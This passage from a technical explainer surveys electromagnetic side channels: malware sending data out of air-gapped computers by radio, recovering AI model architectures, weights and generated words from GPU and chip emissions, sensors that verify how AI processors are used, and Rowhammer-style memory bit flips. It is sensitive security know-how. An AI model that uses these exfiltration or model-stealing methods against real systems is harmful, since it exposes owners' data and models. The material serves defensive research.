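| RAMBO (2024) | Three desktops | Software radio | 7 m | 100 | None |

### Why the rates differ so much

A receiver tells a 0 from a 1 by the energy it collects during each bit. At a tenth of the rate, each bit lasts ten times as long, so the receiver collects ten times the energy, or 10 decibels more. In the far field, that multiplies the range by about 3.2. RAMBO's range of 3 metres at 1,000 bits a second should therefore grow to about 9.5 metres at 100, which is consistent with error-free reception at 7 metres. The rule is only rough, though. At 200 bits a second it predicts a range of 6.7 metres, but two of the machines already had error rates of 3 to 4% at 4.5 metres.

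Another group's channel, EMLoRa, takes this trade of speed for distance much further. Zhan and colleagues list it at 14 bits a second over 250 metres without errors. By the same rule, slowing BitJabber from 1,000 to 14 bits a second would extend its range from 6 metres to about 50. The two results may be closer than they look, because the size of the room limited BitJabber's range to 6 metres, but a better antenna, quieter surroundings or more robust coding probably contributed to EMLoRa's range too. Zhan and colleagues say they estimated some of the figures in their list from other papers' descriptions.

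Shannon's formula implies that high data rates need a wide band of frequencies. The AIR-FI signal from the DDR4 machines was about 1 kilohertz wide. If the signal has ten times the power of the noise, a band this narrow can carry at most about 3,500 bits a second, and no realistic signal strength would raise that to 300,000. BitJabber's fastest mode spread its sidebands over almost 25 megahertz. A band that wide lets in more noise, so this mode needs a strong signal, such as the one close to the machine.

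The choice of receiver can change the bit rate by a factor of ten to several hundred. In the AIR-FI tests, the software radio received ten times as many bits a second as the Wi-Fi adapter in its faster mode, from the same machines at similar distances. The gap between GSMem's phone and its dedicated receiver was larger. A software radio provides the whole signal for processing, while the adapter provides only a limited number of signal-strength readings a second, and each bit has to last long enough for several of them.

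A program's control over its own timing also limits the signals it can send. Camurati and Francillon point out in *Noise-SDR* that software has no timer as precise as a radio transmitter's and cannot control the carrier's frequency. In their experiments, a program could shape a range of frequencies tens of kilohertz wide on older phone processors and a few megahertz wide on newer ones. On a desktop, the operating system may also interrupt the program halfway through a bit. Zhan and colleagues stopped at 100,000 signals a second because the memory accesses behind each signal took several hundred nanoseconds and signal lengths became too irregular at higher speeds.

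They traced their remaining errors to three causes. At long range, the signal was too weak. At short range, some errors occurred when the rate of memory accesses shifted unexpectedly, probably because other programs were using the memory. Others occurred when the sender did not load the next piece of data in time and sent the wrong signal. The newest machine had the strongest emissions but also the most errors at close range, because its access rate shifted most often, which a better receiver would not have fixed.

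Errors reduce the amount of usable data below the raw bit rate. If they strike at random, the highest rate at which perfect coding could deliver data reliably is

R_useful = R · [1 + p log₂ p + (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)]

Here R is the raw rate in bits per second and p is the bit error rate. When p is 50%, the received bits are no better than random guesses, and the useful rate is zero. RAMBO's 1,000 bits a second with 4% errors could carry at most about 760 useful bits a second. At 1,000 bits a second with 38% errors, the useful rate could still be as high as 42 bits a second, enough to send a 4,096-bit key in a little over a minute and a half. A real attacker would get a lower rate, because codes that work so close to the limit need long messages and a well-synchronised receiver.

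### Have other researchers confirmed the results?

Zhan and colleagues retested GSMem as a baseline for BitJabber, sending 1,000 bits a second from two Dell computers. With the antenna close by, they measured 4.67% errors on the first and none on the second, compared with 0.087% in the original paper. Through the wall, the error rates rose to 38% and 5.5% respectively. In the 2022 tests, they found it very hard to make GSMem work beyond 1 metre, whereas its inventors had reported a range of over 30 metres.

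This confirms the effect but casts doubt on how well the range would hold in other settings. The retest used different computers and a much cheaper receiver than the original experiment, and it took place in an office with a strong signal of unknown origin near the first Dell's memory clock frequency. The researchers also had an interest in their own method doing better, although they did tune GSMem to the frequencies where memory activity had the greatest effect. BitJabber's result came from the same office, which had radio stations, mobile phone masts and other electronics in the background, so it was not obtained in a quiet laboratory.

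Camurati and Francillon, who worked at a different institution from Guri, produced radio signals from memory accesses on smartphones, a laptop, a desktop and a small network-connected device. They could imitate several standard radio protocols, and they tracked a Samsung phone from up to 5 metres away using a signal weaker than the background noise. Their results make it very unlikely that the basic effect depends on one laboratory's equipment. They did not test the ranges and rates of AIR-FI and RAMBO, which come from Guri's own measurements.

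All these groups measured one transmitting computer at a time. Zhan and colleagues expect servers to emit as strongly as desktops, but they tested only desktops. None of the tests in the table involved a rack of similar machines whose memory clocks run at nearly the same frequency.

### What the attacker would need

The attacker has to get hostile software onto the isolated computer and a receiver to within a few metres of it. With GSMem and AIR-FI, the attacker would infect a phone or other wireless device that somebody already keeps nearby, so two intrusions have to succeed. BitJabber and RAMBO require someone to bring a software radio and an antenna. Aiming the antenna also takes effort, because a computer radiates more strongly in some directions than in others. Zhan and colleagues found that the best position was harder to find farther from the computer.

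The computer should also be fairly idle. Zhan and colleagues ran their tests on machines running little else. In the AIR-FI tests, Guri found that the signal dropped to 4.8 decibels above the noise when six processor cores ran heavy calculations, and to 3.1 decibels with eight. A program can measure how busy the memory is and wait for a quiet period, so on a computer that is idle at night, other work only delays the transmission. Running the program inside a virtual machine, a simulated computer that isolates software from the real hardware, gives little protection. It changed the signal by at most 1 decibel in the AIR-FI tests. In the RAMBO tests, Guri measured error rates below 1% from a virtual machine, though he warns that heavy work elsewhere on the same computer could interrupt the transmission.

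Researchers have responded to the objection that these attacks are impractical. When he announced GSMem, Guri argued that organisations often allow phones near air-gapped computers they believe to be secure, eWeek reported. In his RAMBO paper, he addresses the need to infect the computer first by pointing to more than 25 known pieces of malware aimed at air-gapped or highly secured systems, including Stuxnet and Agent.BTZ, a worm that reached classified US military networks. Zhan and colleagues answer two other objections, that physical covert channels are too slow and that they need a clear path to the receiver, with their high data rates and the wall test. They treat how the malware gets in as outside the scope of their work.

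Known malware has reached isolated computers, often on USB drives, but neither AIR-FI nor RAMBO cites a real case in which such software sent its data out by radio. Guri notes that malware which arrives on a USB drive can carry data out on the same drive. A drive holds far more than any of these channels could send in a day, and nobody has to stand nearby with an antenna. Radio is therefore most useful to an attacker where software or media can enter a facility but nothing may leave it, or where the data is as short as a password or an encryption key.

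## What AI processors reveal through their emissions

All the channels in the last section need hostile software on the isolated machine. An eavesdropper may be able to learn about an AI model without it, because running the model already produces heavy, regular memory traffic whose pattern depends on the model.

Most AI models are neural networks, which process data in a series of steps called layers. Each layer combines its input with stored numbers called weights and passes the result to the next layer. An eavesdropper may want the model's architecture, its weights or the data passing through it. The architecture, which is the list of layers with their types and sizes, is the easiest to recover because it shapes the timing of the whole computation. The weights, which developers set by training the model at great expense, affect only fine details of the signal. But they stay the same between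 runs, so an eavesdropper can average the signal over millions of runs. A user's text also affects only fine details, and it may pass through the processor just once.

### How layers shape memory traffic

A graphics processor, or GPU, runs each layer of a neural network as one or more small programs that load weights and input from memory, do the arithmetic and write back the output. The share of time spent moving data depends on the type of layer. The second layer of VGG16, an image-recognition network, is convolutional, so it slides small filters across a grid, with 64 filters and 224 by 224 positions. It uses each of its 36,864 weights 50,176 times per image, so it does a lot of arithmetic on data it has already loaded. One of VGG16's last layers is fully connected, which means that every input affects every output. It uses each of its about 16.8 million weights only once per image, so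 it spends most of its time reading memory.

Memory traffic changes the strength of the memory clock's emission, so an antenna can pick up these patterns. Liang, Zhan and colleagues showed this in *CLAIRVOYANCE* (2022) with an Nvidia RTX 2080 graphics card. The card's memory makes 13.6 billion transfers a second, and the useful signal was at an eighth of that rate, 1.7 gigahertz. Whenever a neural network started running, the card switched to its second-highest performance level and stayed there, so an eavesdropper would know which frequency to tune to.

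Each type of layer produced a signal with a recognisable shape. The signal from a convolutional layer began with strong spikes as data moved through memory, then followed an arc and ended in a gap. The signal from a fully connected layer was even throughout. Sharp dips when the GPU synchronised its work marked the boundaries between layers. Some layers were too brief to see, but the researchers could infer a few. A pooling layer, for instance, shrinks the grid, so the convolutional layer after it took about half as long as the one before.

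A layer's duration also gave clues to its settings. For one input size, a layer with 64 3-by-3 filters lasted 27,479 samples on average, and one with 128 lasted 52,760. Other settings were harder to tell apart. When the filters moved two positions at a time, a layer with 32 filters lasted 9,658 samples and one with 64 lasted 10,047, while individual runs typically varied by 100 to 300 samples. Liang and colleagues suggest recording several runs to distinguish such cases.

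The researchers placed the antenna 2 metres from the computer, first with nothing in between and then behind a 16-centimetre drywall partition. Behind the wall, noise hid the layers until the researchers undid the effect of spread-spectrum clocking with a technique from earlier work on detecting Rowhammer attacks. They called their results preliminary. They identified the layers by eye, gave no overall accuracy and recovered no weights. The layers were no longer distinguishable when the images were only 28 by 28 pixels.

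### ModelSpy

Xiao and colleagues automated this kind of analysis in ModelSpy, which they presented at the NDSS security conference in February 2026. They tested five Nvidia cards released between 2020 and 2023: the RTX 3060, 3060 Ti, 3070, 4060 and 4060 Ti. The paper calls these cards high-end, although Nvidia sold faster consumer cards in both generations. The cards' memory clocks ran above 6 gigahertz, the upper limit of the team's software radio, so they tuned it to 5 gigahertz, just below the busiest Wi-Fi channels. They could still detect the neural networks at that frequency, which they attribute to abrupt changes in memory traffic spreading energy far from the clock frequency. The receiver and antenna fitted in a 20-litre backpack.

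ModelSpy uses its own neural network to label each moment of a recording with a type of layer and then estimate that layer's settings. Training it takes many labelled examples, which are laborious to produce from radio recordings because the antenna is not synchronised with the GPU. But Nvidia's profiling software can log memory reads and writes inside the GPU together with the layer running at each moment. The logged memory activity rises and falls in step with the emission, so the researchers trained ModelSpy mainly on logs and adjusted it with a smaller set of radio recordings. This raised its accuracy in finding layers from 92.5% to 97.6%. An attacker would need the profiling software only on his own machine.

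The researchers generated 2,820 networks with between 2 and 152 layers and ran each one ten times on every card, for a total of 141,000 trials. Of these, 115,000 produced internal memory logs and 26,000 produced radio recordings. The researchers tested ModelSpy on half of the radio recordings, those from 260 networks not used in its training.

On this test, ModelSpy was 97.6% accurate in finding layers and 94.0% accurate in estimating their settings. The first figure is the share of moments it labelled correctly, so long layers count for more than short ones. ModelSpy did less well when judged by its list of layers, because correcting the list meant adding, deleting or replacing entries equal to 14% of it on average. The figure was about 5% for variants of AlexNet, a simple image-recognition network, and 20% for ResNet-101, which is much deeper.

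An attacker may not need a perfect copy of a network's architecture. When the researchers trained four reconstructed networks to classify small images, each came within about one percentage point of the original's accuracy. That is weak evidence that the copies were exact, because many different architectures do well on this task. The researchers also tried to fool five networks with slightly altered images designed on a substitute network. In the paper's results for one set of images, the attack succeeded on average about 31% of the time when the substitute combined several common architectures, 54% when it used ModelSpy's reconstruction, and 56% when it used the exact architecture.

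The paper's summary gives both the 97.6% accuracy and a range of up to 6 metres, but the accuracy comes from recordings made 1 metre away. The researchers tested longer distances and other difficult conditions with fewer networks, mostly on one card.

| Test | Accuracy in finding layers | Accuracy in estimating settings |
|---|---|---|
| All five cards, 1 m | 97.6% | 94.0% |
| RTX 3060 Ti, no obstacle | 97.1% | 88.4% |
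| RTX 3060 Ti, concrete wall | 96.1% | 85.7% |
| RTX 3060 Ti, busy Wi-Fi access point 1 m away | 88.4% | 80.7% |
| RTX 3060 Ti, 5 m | About 87% | About 82% |
| RTX 3060 Ti, 7 m | 42.3% | – |
| Training on one card generation, testing on the other | 70.5% | About 68% |
| Training with one AI software library (PyTorch), testing with another (TensorFlow) | 66.9% | 65.3% |

The concrete wall had little effect, just as an office wall had little effect on deliberate signals in the BitJabber tests. Differences between the attacker's training conditions and the victim's setup mattered much more. Training on both software libraries restored accuracy to about 95%. For unfamiliar hardware, the best remedy is to obtain the same card, although cards from the same generation often gave results around 90%. The researchers say that a preliminary test with a parabolic antenna worked from over 10 metres.

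Most of the networks in the test were image classifiers and other designs far smaller than today's large language models. They handled between 64 and 784 inputs at a time, which kept the GPU busy. ModelSpy also reconstructed variants of BERT, an early language model, but correcting the results would take edits equal to about 9% of the layers. Xiao and colleagues show recordings of newer language models with visible repeating blocks, but they present work on these models as a possible extension.

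### Reading settings at the chip

A probe on the chip picks up a cleaner signal than an antenna across the room. NC State's *Researchers Demonstrate New Technique for Stealing AI Models* describes how Kurian and colleagues placed a probe on a Google Edge TPU, a small AI processor for devices such as cameras. Their method, TPUXtract, recovers the type and all the settings of each layer of an AI model, with a reported accuracy of 99.91%.

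TPUXtract rebuilds a network one layer at a time. It compares the signal from the first layer with about 5,000 candidates recorded on an identical chip, picks the closest match, and uses that match to choose the candidates for the next layer. A 50-layer network therefore takes about 250,000 comparisons. Trying every combination would take 5,000⁵⁰ comparisons, a number with 185 digits.

TPUXtract recovers only the AI model's architecture, although the press release describes this as stealing the model. To get a working copy, the attacker would still have to train a model with that architecture. If the victim uses a published architecture, as many companies do, the attacker may learn little that he could not have looked up.

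### Recovering weights

Weights are harder because the attacker must detect how the values in a calculation affect the signal, as well as when the calculation takes place. A layer multiplies inputs by weights and adds the products one after another:

s_k = s_(k−1) + w_k x_k

Here w_k is a weight, x_k is the input it multiplies, and s_k is the running total. When the processor replaces one total with the next, some of the stored bits flip. Each flip uses a little energy and slightly changes the emission. An attacker who knows the inputs and the previous total can try every possible value of w_k and predict how many bits would flip in each recorded run. The correct value's predictions should match the recordings best. An 8-bit weight has only 256 possible values, and after finding the right one, the attacker can move on to the next weight.

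*BarraCUDA* (Horvath, Chmielewski and colleagues, 2023) used this approach to recover weights from the GPUs of two small Nvidia computers, the Jetson Nano and the Jetson Orin Nano. Earlier attacks on GPUs had recovered only architectures. A GPU runs many calculations at once, and their timing can vary, so any one weight has a very faint effect on the emissions. The attack on the Jetson Nano took ten days of recording and one or two more to align the recordings. *Securing Deep Learning Hardware* (2026), a survey of such attacks, puts the number of recordings at around 15 million. The attack on the Orin Nano took one day of recording and one of alignment.

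After that, each weight took five or six minutes of computation. At five minutes each, a million weights would take one computer about nine and a half years, or a thousand computers three and a half days. A billion weights, as in a small language model, would take the same thousand computers nine and a half years. Horvath and colleagues conclude that well-resourced attackers could copy networks of moderate size. They assume the attacker knows the architecture and can open the device to place a probe near the chip. When they reported the attack to Nvidia, the company acknowledged it and advised users to prevent physical access.

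Newer GPUs do most of their AI arithmetic in Tensor Cores, circuits that multiply whole blocks of numbers at once. *Kraken* (Horvath, Shumailov and colleagues, 2026) extended the attack to these circuits on the Orin Nano. Tensor Cores apply the same weight to several inputs simultaneously, so the researchers predicted the combined effect of those multiplications. They recovered all 288 weights in the first layer of a two-layer network. The paper gives the average number of recordings needed as 300,000 in one sentence and 100,000 in the next, but both are far below the millions that *BarraCUDA* required. For one weight, combining measurements from three moments when the chip used it reduced the number to just over 10,000.

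The researchers had to choose inputs that made each result depend on only one unknown weight. That is possible with an image network, but a language model first converts every word into a fixed list of numbers, so an attacker cannot feed it arbitrary values.

#### A language model at one metre

*Kraken* also describes a longer-range test, with an antenna placed 100 centimetres from an RTX 4090 card and glass in between. The card ran Llama 3.2 1B, a language model with about a billion weights. The researchers tuned to the processor's clock, at 2,565 megahertz, because they expected it to carry more information about the values in the calculation than the memory's emission, which was much stronger. This difference in strength may be one reason why architectures are readable from several metres away while weights are barely detectable from one metre.

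The attack targeted single weights from three parts of the model's first layer, assuming the attacker already knew the seven weights used alongside each one. That left 5,106 possible values for each target. After 2 million recordings, the correct value ranked first in one case, fifth in another and twelfth in the third. Guessing would have ranked it around 2,500th on average, so the signal clearly depended on the weights, but the attack identified only one of the three outright.

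Without the seven known weights, the attacker would face about 20 trillion combinations for each weight. Horvath and colleagues say that exploiting the far-field leak is "not yet practical", but they point out that many companies adapt an openly available model by training a small set of additional weights. A typical version of this method adds about 33,000 weights to a block of 4.2 million (2,048 by 2,048). An attacker who has the original model needs to recover only the added weights.

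The number of tokens (the words or pieces of words that a language model produces one at a time) was much easier to determine. Each token requires one pass through the model, and the passes were clearly visible in the recordings, so an eavesdropper could estimate the length of a reply without recovering any of its text.

### Recovering text

In *Physical Side-Channel Attacks on Edge LLMs*, Alhalawani, Acar and colleagues (2026) tried to recover the text itself. They ran a version of Llama 3.2 1B on a Raspberry Pi 5, a cheap single-board computer, using its main processor instead of a GPU. They held a probe against the underside of the circuit board, directly opposite the processor.

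Before producing a token, the model summarizes the text so far in a list of 2,048 numbers called the hidden state. It then multiplies this list by a large table to score each of the 128,256 tokens in its vocabulary. On the Raspberry Pi, this last multiplication took about 22.5 milliseconds, and the emission during that time depended on the numbers in the hidden state.

In the first test, the model had to reply with "hello" followed by one of 50 sensitive words, such as "cancer" or "depression". The researchers made 120,750 recordings and trained an image-recognition network on pictures of the signal's frequencies over time. The network identified the right word from a single new recording 97.2% of the time, compared with 2% for random guessing. Accuracy was still 89% with 250 training recordings per word instead of roughly 1,700.

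This classifier can only choose from its list of 50 words. When the model produced other medical words, the classifier chose wrong ones with high confidence, though an eavesdropper could still infer that the conversation was about health. To recover words outside the list, the researchers estimated the hidden state from the emission and used the model's public table to rank every token in the vocabulary. For the 50 familiar words, the correct token ranked first 94.3% of the time. For 25 words left out of training, the best version ranked the correct token in the top 100 in 67% of recordings, but never in the top five.

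The third test was an attempt to recover the user's prompt. A separate language model turned the estimated hidden state back into text, and the result contained the right sensitive word in 88.7% of 1,024 cases. But every prompt was a request to say only "hello" and one other word. The test therefore mostly repeats the recovery of a single word and does not show that the method could reconstruct an ordinary question.

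The conditions also favoured the attacker. The researchers fixed the processor's speed and used a signal from the device to mark the start of each calculation, although they expect an attacker could find the start from the recording itself. They took the training and test recordings from the same collection, and they acknowledge that a real attacker would have to cope with changes between recording sessions. The attacker also knew the word's position, because the word always came second in the reply.

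### From single devices to data centres

| Experiment | Hardware | Distance | What the researchers recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLAIRVOYANCE | One RTX 2080 card | 2 m | Layer types and some settings |
| ModelSpy | Five consumer cards, one at a time | Up to 6 m | Layer types and settings |
| TPUXtract | Google Edge TPU | Probe on the chip | Layer types and settings |
| BarraCUDA | Two small Jetson computers | Probe at the chip | Weights, at 5–6 minutes each after recording |
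| Kraken, near field | Jetson Orin Nano | Probe at the chip | All 288 weights of one layer |
| Kraken, far field | RTX 4090 card | 1 m | One weight outright and close guesses at two others |
| Alhalawani and colleagues | Raspberry Pi 5 | Probe at the circuit board | Words from a list of 50, rough guesses at others |

Each of these experiments recorded one device running one model, and in nearly every case the attacker could practise on hardware of the same type. None involved a rack of data-centre processors, and Xiao and colleagues leave even a computer with several GPUs to future work.

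How a data centre divides work among its GPUs might make it harder or easier to eavesdrop on. If eight GPUs with equally strong emissions run unrelated jobs, the combined emissions of the other seven are about 8.5 decibels stronger than the target's. If each GPU runs different layers of the same model, an eavesdropper has to separate their emissions, and Xiao and colleagues suggest using several antennas. But operators often split every layer of a large model across several GPUs, which then start and finish each layer at almost the same time. Their emissions would follow the same pattern, and together might even make it stronger.

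Most data-centre AI processors also use a different kind of memory, HBM, which sits in the same package as the processor. The wires between them are a few millimetres long, so the current loops are smaller and should radiate less. But each HBM stack has at least a thousand data wires, so far more of them switch at once. Only measurements could show which effect is larger.

Data-centre processors also tend to serve many users at once. Liang and colleagues and Xiao and colleagues both suggest running a second network on the same GPU as a defence, because it obscures the pattern of the first. A heavily shared processor may get some of this protection from its normal workload.

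### Using the signals to detect misuse

GPU owners can use emissions to check what their hardware is doing. In cryptojacking, criminals break into computers and use their GPUs to mine cryptocurrency at the owner's expense. *Cryptomining cannot Change its Spots* (Gangwal and Conti, 2019) proposes detecting this hidden mining from magnetic fields. *MagTracer* (Xiao, Li and colleagues, 2023) describes a detector for GPUs built from a Raspberry Pi and a magnetic sensor costing about $3.

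MagTracer does not use the memory clock. Its sensor touches the outside of the computer's case and measures the slowly changing magnetic field of the cables that supply the GPU with power. For a long, straight wire, the strength of this field is

B = μ₀I / (2πr)

Here B is the field in teslas, μ₀ is the magnetic constant (about 1.26 × 10⁻⁶), I is the current in amperes and r is the distance in metres. A GPU may draw up to 30 amperes while mining, which produces a field of about 100 microteslas at 6 centimetres, roughly twice the Earth's magnetic field.

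Mining programs alternate between heavy calculation and many memory reads in a very regular cycle. On a GTX 1080 Ti card, this cycle produced a distinct peak in the magnetic signal at about 1.5 kilohertz. Training a neural network, drawing 3D graphics, decoding video and simulating physics produced no such peak. Removing either the calculation or the memory reads from the mining program eliminated the peak. Its frequency varies from card to card, but MagTracer can estimate it from the card's specifications.

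Across 14 GPU models from Nvidia and AMD, MagTracer detected over 98% of mining on average and wrongly flagged other programs less than 0.7% of the time. Even that error rate could be a nuisance in a large installation, because at 0.7%, a thousand checks a day on machines that are not mining would produce seven false alarms. MagTracer's main advantage over security software is that it is separate from the computer and has no network connection, so an attacker who remotely takes full control of the computer cannot switch it off.

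The same independence could help verify how AI processors are used. Suppose a company may run existing models but has agreed not to train large new ones. An inspector could place sensors on the power cables or near the processors and check whether the readings fit the declared work, without trusting the company's software. Physical readings can distinguish some kinds of work, since MagTracer could tell mining from neural-network training and ModelSpy could tell one type of layer from another. Neither experiment tested whether readings can distinguish training a model from running one.

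Verification would also face a more capable opponent than the one in MagTracer, which assumes that the attacker is far away and cannot touch the sensor. A company that wanted to cheat would control the building, the hardware and the power supply. It could shield the processors, run decoy programs or move the forbidden work to machines that the inspector does not know about.

An honest company might object for a different reason, because a sensor that can identify what its processors are doing could also reveal the design of its models. ModelSpy needed only 10,000 readings a second to reconstruct an architecture. Less frequent readings would reduce this risk. ResNet-101 takes about a tenth of a second to run on the cards in the ModelSpy tests, so a sensor that reported only the average over each second would blur the model's layers together while still recording total energy use.

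## How repeated access flips bits in neighbouring memory rows

In Rowhammer, a program opens one row of memory so often that bits flip in the neighbouring rows, even though the program never writes to them. Kim, Daly and colleagues gave the first detailed public account of the effect in *Flipping Bits in Memory Without Accessing Them* (2014). They tested 129 DDR3 memory modules from three manufacturers and flipped bits in 110 of them, including every module made in 2012 or 2013.

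An operating system keeps programs apart by controlling which addresses each one may use. But it does not control how rows inside a chip affect each other, so a program that stays within its own memory can still corrupt another program's data. Google researchers soon used this to take over a computer from an ordinary program, according to *RowHammer* (Kim, Daly and colleagues, 2016), a short summary of the original study.

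### What an activation does to the next row

A wire called the word line runs along each row and controls the transistors in all its cells. To open the row, the chip raises the voltage on this wire, and to close the row, it lowers the voltage again. Kim and colleagues found that repeating this cycle makes some cells in nearby rows leak charge much faster. They suggested three possible reasons:

- **Coupling between word lines.** Two wires side by side act like the plates of a capacitor, so a voltage change on one briefly shifts the voltage on the other. This can partly switch on the neighbouring row's transistors, and some charge escapes through them.
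- **Charge moving through the silicon.** Switching a word line can give some electrons enough energy to leave their normal path. If they reach a neighbouring row, they may change the charge in its cells or make its transistors leakier.
- **Conductive bridges.** A manufacturing defect can leave a faint connection between two cells, and switching the word line may speed up the flow of charge across it.

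The researchers did not look inside the cells, so they cannot tell from their tests how much each process contributes. At least one large manufacturer told them that all three were possible causes.

The evidence that the cells lose charge is stronger. Some DRAM cells store a 1 as a full capacitor and others store a 0 that way. In the modules the researchers checked, the first kind flipped only from 1 to 0 and the second only from 0 to 1, so in both cases a full capacitor had drained. Reading repeatedly from a row that stayed open caused no errors, which suggests that opening and closing the row causes them. The row that the program opens is safe because opening it restores its charge.

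Rowhammer is electromagnetic interference only in the sense that an electric field links the word lines of the two rows. Descriptions often call it radio or electromagnetic interference, and even *Revisiting RowHammer* (Kim, Patel and colleagues, 2020) attributes it to "electromagnetic interference between nearby cells". But the rows are tens of nanometres apart, millions of times less than the 25-centimetre wavelength of a DDR4-2400 clock signal, and no radio wave has to carry energy between them. The location of the errors also fits a short-range effect. In the three modules that the 2014 study examined most closely, at most 2.5% of the rows that caused errors affected more than two other rows. The activations also emit radio signals that an antenna can pick up to detect Rowhammer, but those signals do not flip the bits.

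### The race between leakage and refresh

A disturbed cell keeps its data as long as the next refresh restores its charge in time. A bit flips only if enough activations take place between two refreshes. The greatest possible number of activations of one row in that time is

N_max = (T − R) / t

T is the refresh window, R is the part of it used for refresh, and t is the shortest time between two activations of the same row. In the 2014 tests, the window was 64 milliseconds, of which refresh took 1.3 milliseconds (8,192 commands of 160 nanoseconds each). The researchers activated a row every 55 nanoseconds, which allows about 1.14 million activations per window.

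The most vulnerable of the three modules flipped its first bit after 139,000 activations (its threshold), about an eighth of the maximum. At 55 nanoseconds each, 139,000 activations take 7.6 milliseconds, so refreshing every row more often than that should prevent errors. Kim and colleagues saw no errors when they refreshed every row at least once every 8 milliseconds, or when they kept the normal refresh window but left more than 500 nanoseconds between activations, which allows at most about 125,000 per window. Ordinary programs seldom activate a row this often, because the processor's caches serve most repeated requests.

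Manufacturers test for cells that lose charge unusually fast on their own, but those tests would miss most of the cells at risk from Rowhammer, because Kim and colleagues found almost no overlap between the two groups. Over 70% of the affected cells flipped in all ten runs of a test. Temperature made little difference, with error counts at 30, 50 and 70 °C differing by less than 15%.

### How the threshold fell

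In 2020, Kim, Patel and colleagues measured thresholds for 1,580 chips after turning off every Rowhammer defence they could. The chips included DDR3, DDR4 and LPDDR4, a low-power type used in phones and thin laptops. They activated the rows on both sides of each target row, the most damaging arrangement, and counted each row's activations separately. Their figures therefore need to be doubled before they can be compared with the 2014 figure of 139,000 activations of a single row.

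| Memory | Lowest threshold per activated row | Total activations |
|---|---|---|
| DDR3, 2014 study | 139,000 (one row) | 139,000 |
| DDR3, older chips | 69,200 | 138,400 |
| DDR3, newer chips | 22,400 | 44,800 |
| DDR4, older chips | 17,500 | 35,000 |
| DDR4, newer chips | 10,000 | 20,000 |
| LPDDR4, older chips | 16,800 | 33,600 |
| LPDDR4, newer chips | 4,800 | 9,600 |

At about 50 nanoseconds each, 9,600 activations take roughly half a millisecond. A refresh window of 32 or 64 milliseconds is long enough for about 65 to 130 times that many.

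Shrinking the cells makes bit flips more likely. A smaller capacitor holds less charge, so a smaller loss can flip its bit. The rows are closer together, which strengthens the coupling between them. Manufacturing is also harder to control, which leaves more cells that are unusually easy to disturb.

The decline was not steady, however. In the 2014 study, the number of errors jumped when a manufacturer appeared to introduce a new production process, then fell as the process matured. Two of the newest modules from one manufacturer had at most one vulnerable cell each, while slightly older ones had millions. A newer chip is more likely to be vulnerable, but its age alone does not determine whether it is.

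### Six stacks of high-bandwidth memory

In *Read Disturbance in High Bandwidth Memory* (2023), Olgun, Osseiran and colleagues tested six stacks of HBM2, an earlier generation of the layered memory in data-centre AI processors. They used boards with programmable chips instead of AI processors so they could control every memory command. For most tests, they turned off refresh and error correction to observe the cells directly.

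Bits flipped in every tested row. In the most vulnerable row, the first bit flipped after 14,531 activations of each of its two neighbours, which took 1.3 milliseconds. The lowest thresholds in the other five stacks were between 15,500 and 18,087 activations. In the row with the most flips, 247 of 8,192 bits flipped, or about 3%.

Vulnerability varied widely within each stack. HBM divides its memory into channels that work independently, and in one stack the worst channel had twice the error rate of the best. In five of the six stacks, the channels differed from each other more than the stacks did on average. The researchers think this is because manufacturers build each stack from separate pieces of silicon, which vary in quality. The last 832 rows of a bank and 832 rows in the middle also had far fewer errors than the rest.

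The threshold of a single row also changed between measurements. Over 50 repeats, one row's highest threshold was 2.23 times its lowest, although 90% of rows varied by less than 9%. After seven months of continuous power, 18,713 rows had more errors than before and 17,973 had fewer, so there is little sign that the memory as a whole weakened with age. Because individual rows change, one test cannot give a reliable threshold for every row.

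### RowPress

A program can also disturb the neighbouring rows by keeping a row open for longer. *RowPress* (2023) named this effect and measured it in DDR4 modules. The word line stays at a high voltage the whole time the row is open, and each activation does more damage. Olgun and colleagues found the same effect in HBM2:

| Time the row stays open | Average threshold per activated row | Lowest threshold |
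|---|---|---|
| 29 nanoseconds (the usual minimum) | 83,689 | 29,183 |
| 3.9 microseconds | 1,519 | 335 |
| 35.1 microseconds (the longest the standard allows) | 376 | 123 |
| 16 milliseconds | 1 | 1 |

The last line shows how strong the effect can become, but the HBM2 standard does not allow a row to stay open for 16 milliseconds. Within the permitted range, RowPress needs far fewer activations than ordinary Rowhammer, so a defence that only counts activations may not react to it. RowPress also takes longer. Opening each of two rows 376 times, for 35.1 microseconds each time, takes about 26 milliseconds, compared with roughly 7.5 milliseconds for the average row under ordinary Rowhammer.

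RowPress also seems to become more common as cells shrink. *ColumnKeeper* (2026), a study of defences against a related effect, notes that in newer chips every row is vulnerable to RowPress, compared with about 60% of rows in older chips from the same manufacturer.

### ColumnDisturb

Rowhammer and RowPress act along word lines and mostly affect neighbouring rows. In *ColumnDisturb*, Yüksel, Olgun and colleagues (2025) found a third effect that acts along columns and reaches much farther. A wire called the bit line runs down each column and carries charge from the cells to the sensing circuits. Each bit line serves a block of 512 to 1,024 rows and shares its sensing circuits with a bit line in a neighbouring block. Opening one row changes the voltage on all the bit lines in its own block and on half of those in each neighbouring block, so it can disturb cells in as many as 3,072 rows.

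A cell loses charge faster when its capacitor is full and its bit line is held at a low voltage. The researchers suspect that the larger voltage difference drives more charge through the cell's transistor, through the insulation between the capacitor and the bit line, or both. In Micron chips, lowering the average bit line voltage from its maximum to zero made 26 times as many cells flip over 16 seconds. The same change made 1.65 times as many cells flip in SK Hynix chips and 7.5 times as many in Samsung chips. All the flips were from 1 to 0.

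To separate this effect from others, the researchers ignored the eight rows nearest the activated one and excluded cells that lost their data without any activity nearby. They found at least one vulnerable cell in each of the 216 DDR4 chips they tested, and they saw the effect in all four HBM2 chips as well.

Most of these cells are safe in normal use because they take longer than a refresh window to flip. The exception was one Micron module, in which at least four cells flipped after 63.6 milliseconds at 85 °C, just inside DDR4's 64-millisecond window. The affected rows were 374 to 446 rows away from the activated row. These cells would not have flipped with DDR5's normal 32-millisecond refresh window.

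That margin may not last, because in chips of equal capacity from the same manufacturer, the shortest time to a flip fell by a factor of 1.3 to 5 between older and newer versions. Heat also had a much larger effect than in the 2014 Rowhammer tests. Raising the temperature from 45 to 95 °C cut the average time to the first flip by a factor of about 2 in Samsung chips, 5 in Micron chips and 9 in SK Hynix chips.

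### Why faster refresh is not enough

The most direct defence is to refresh every row more often, but a chip cannot read or write data while it refreshes. The share of time it loses is the length of one refresh command divided by the interval between commands. Yüksel and colleagues give the example of a 32-gigabit DDR5 chip, on which each command takes 410 nanoseconds. With one command every 3.9 microseconds, the chip loses 10.5% of its time. Shortening the refresh window from 32 to 8 milliseconds cuts the interval to 975 nanoseconds and raises the loss to 42%.

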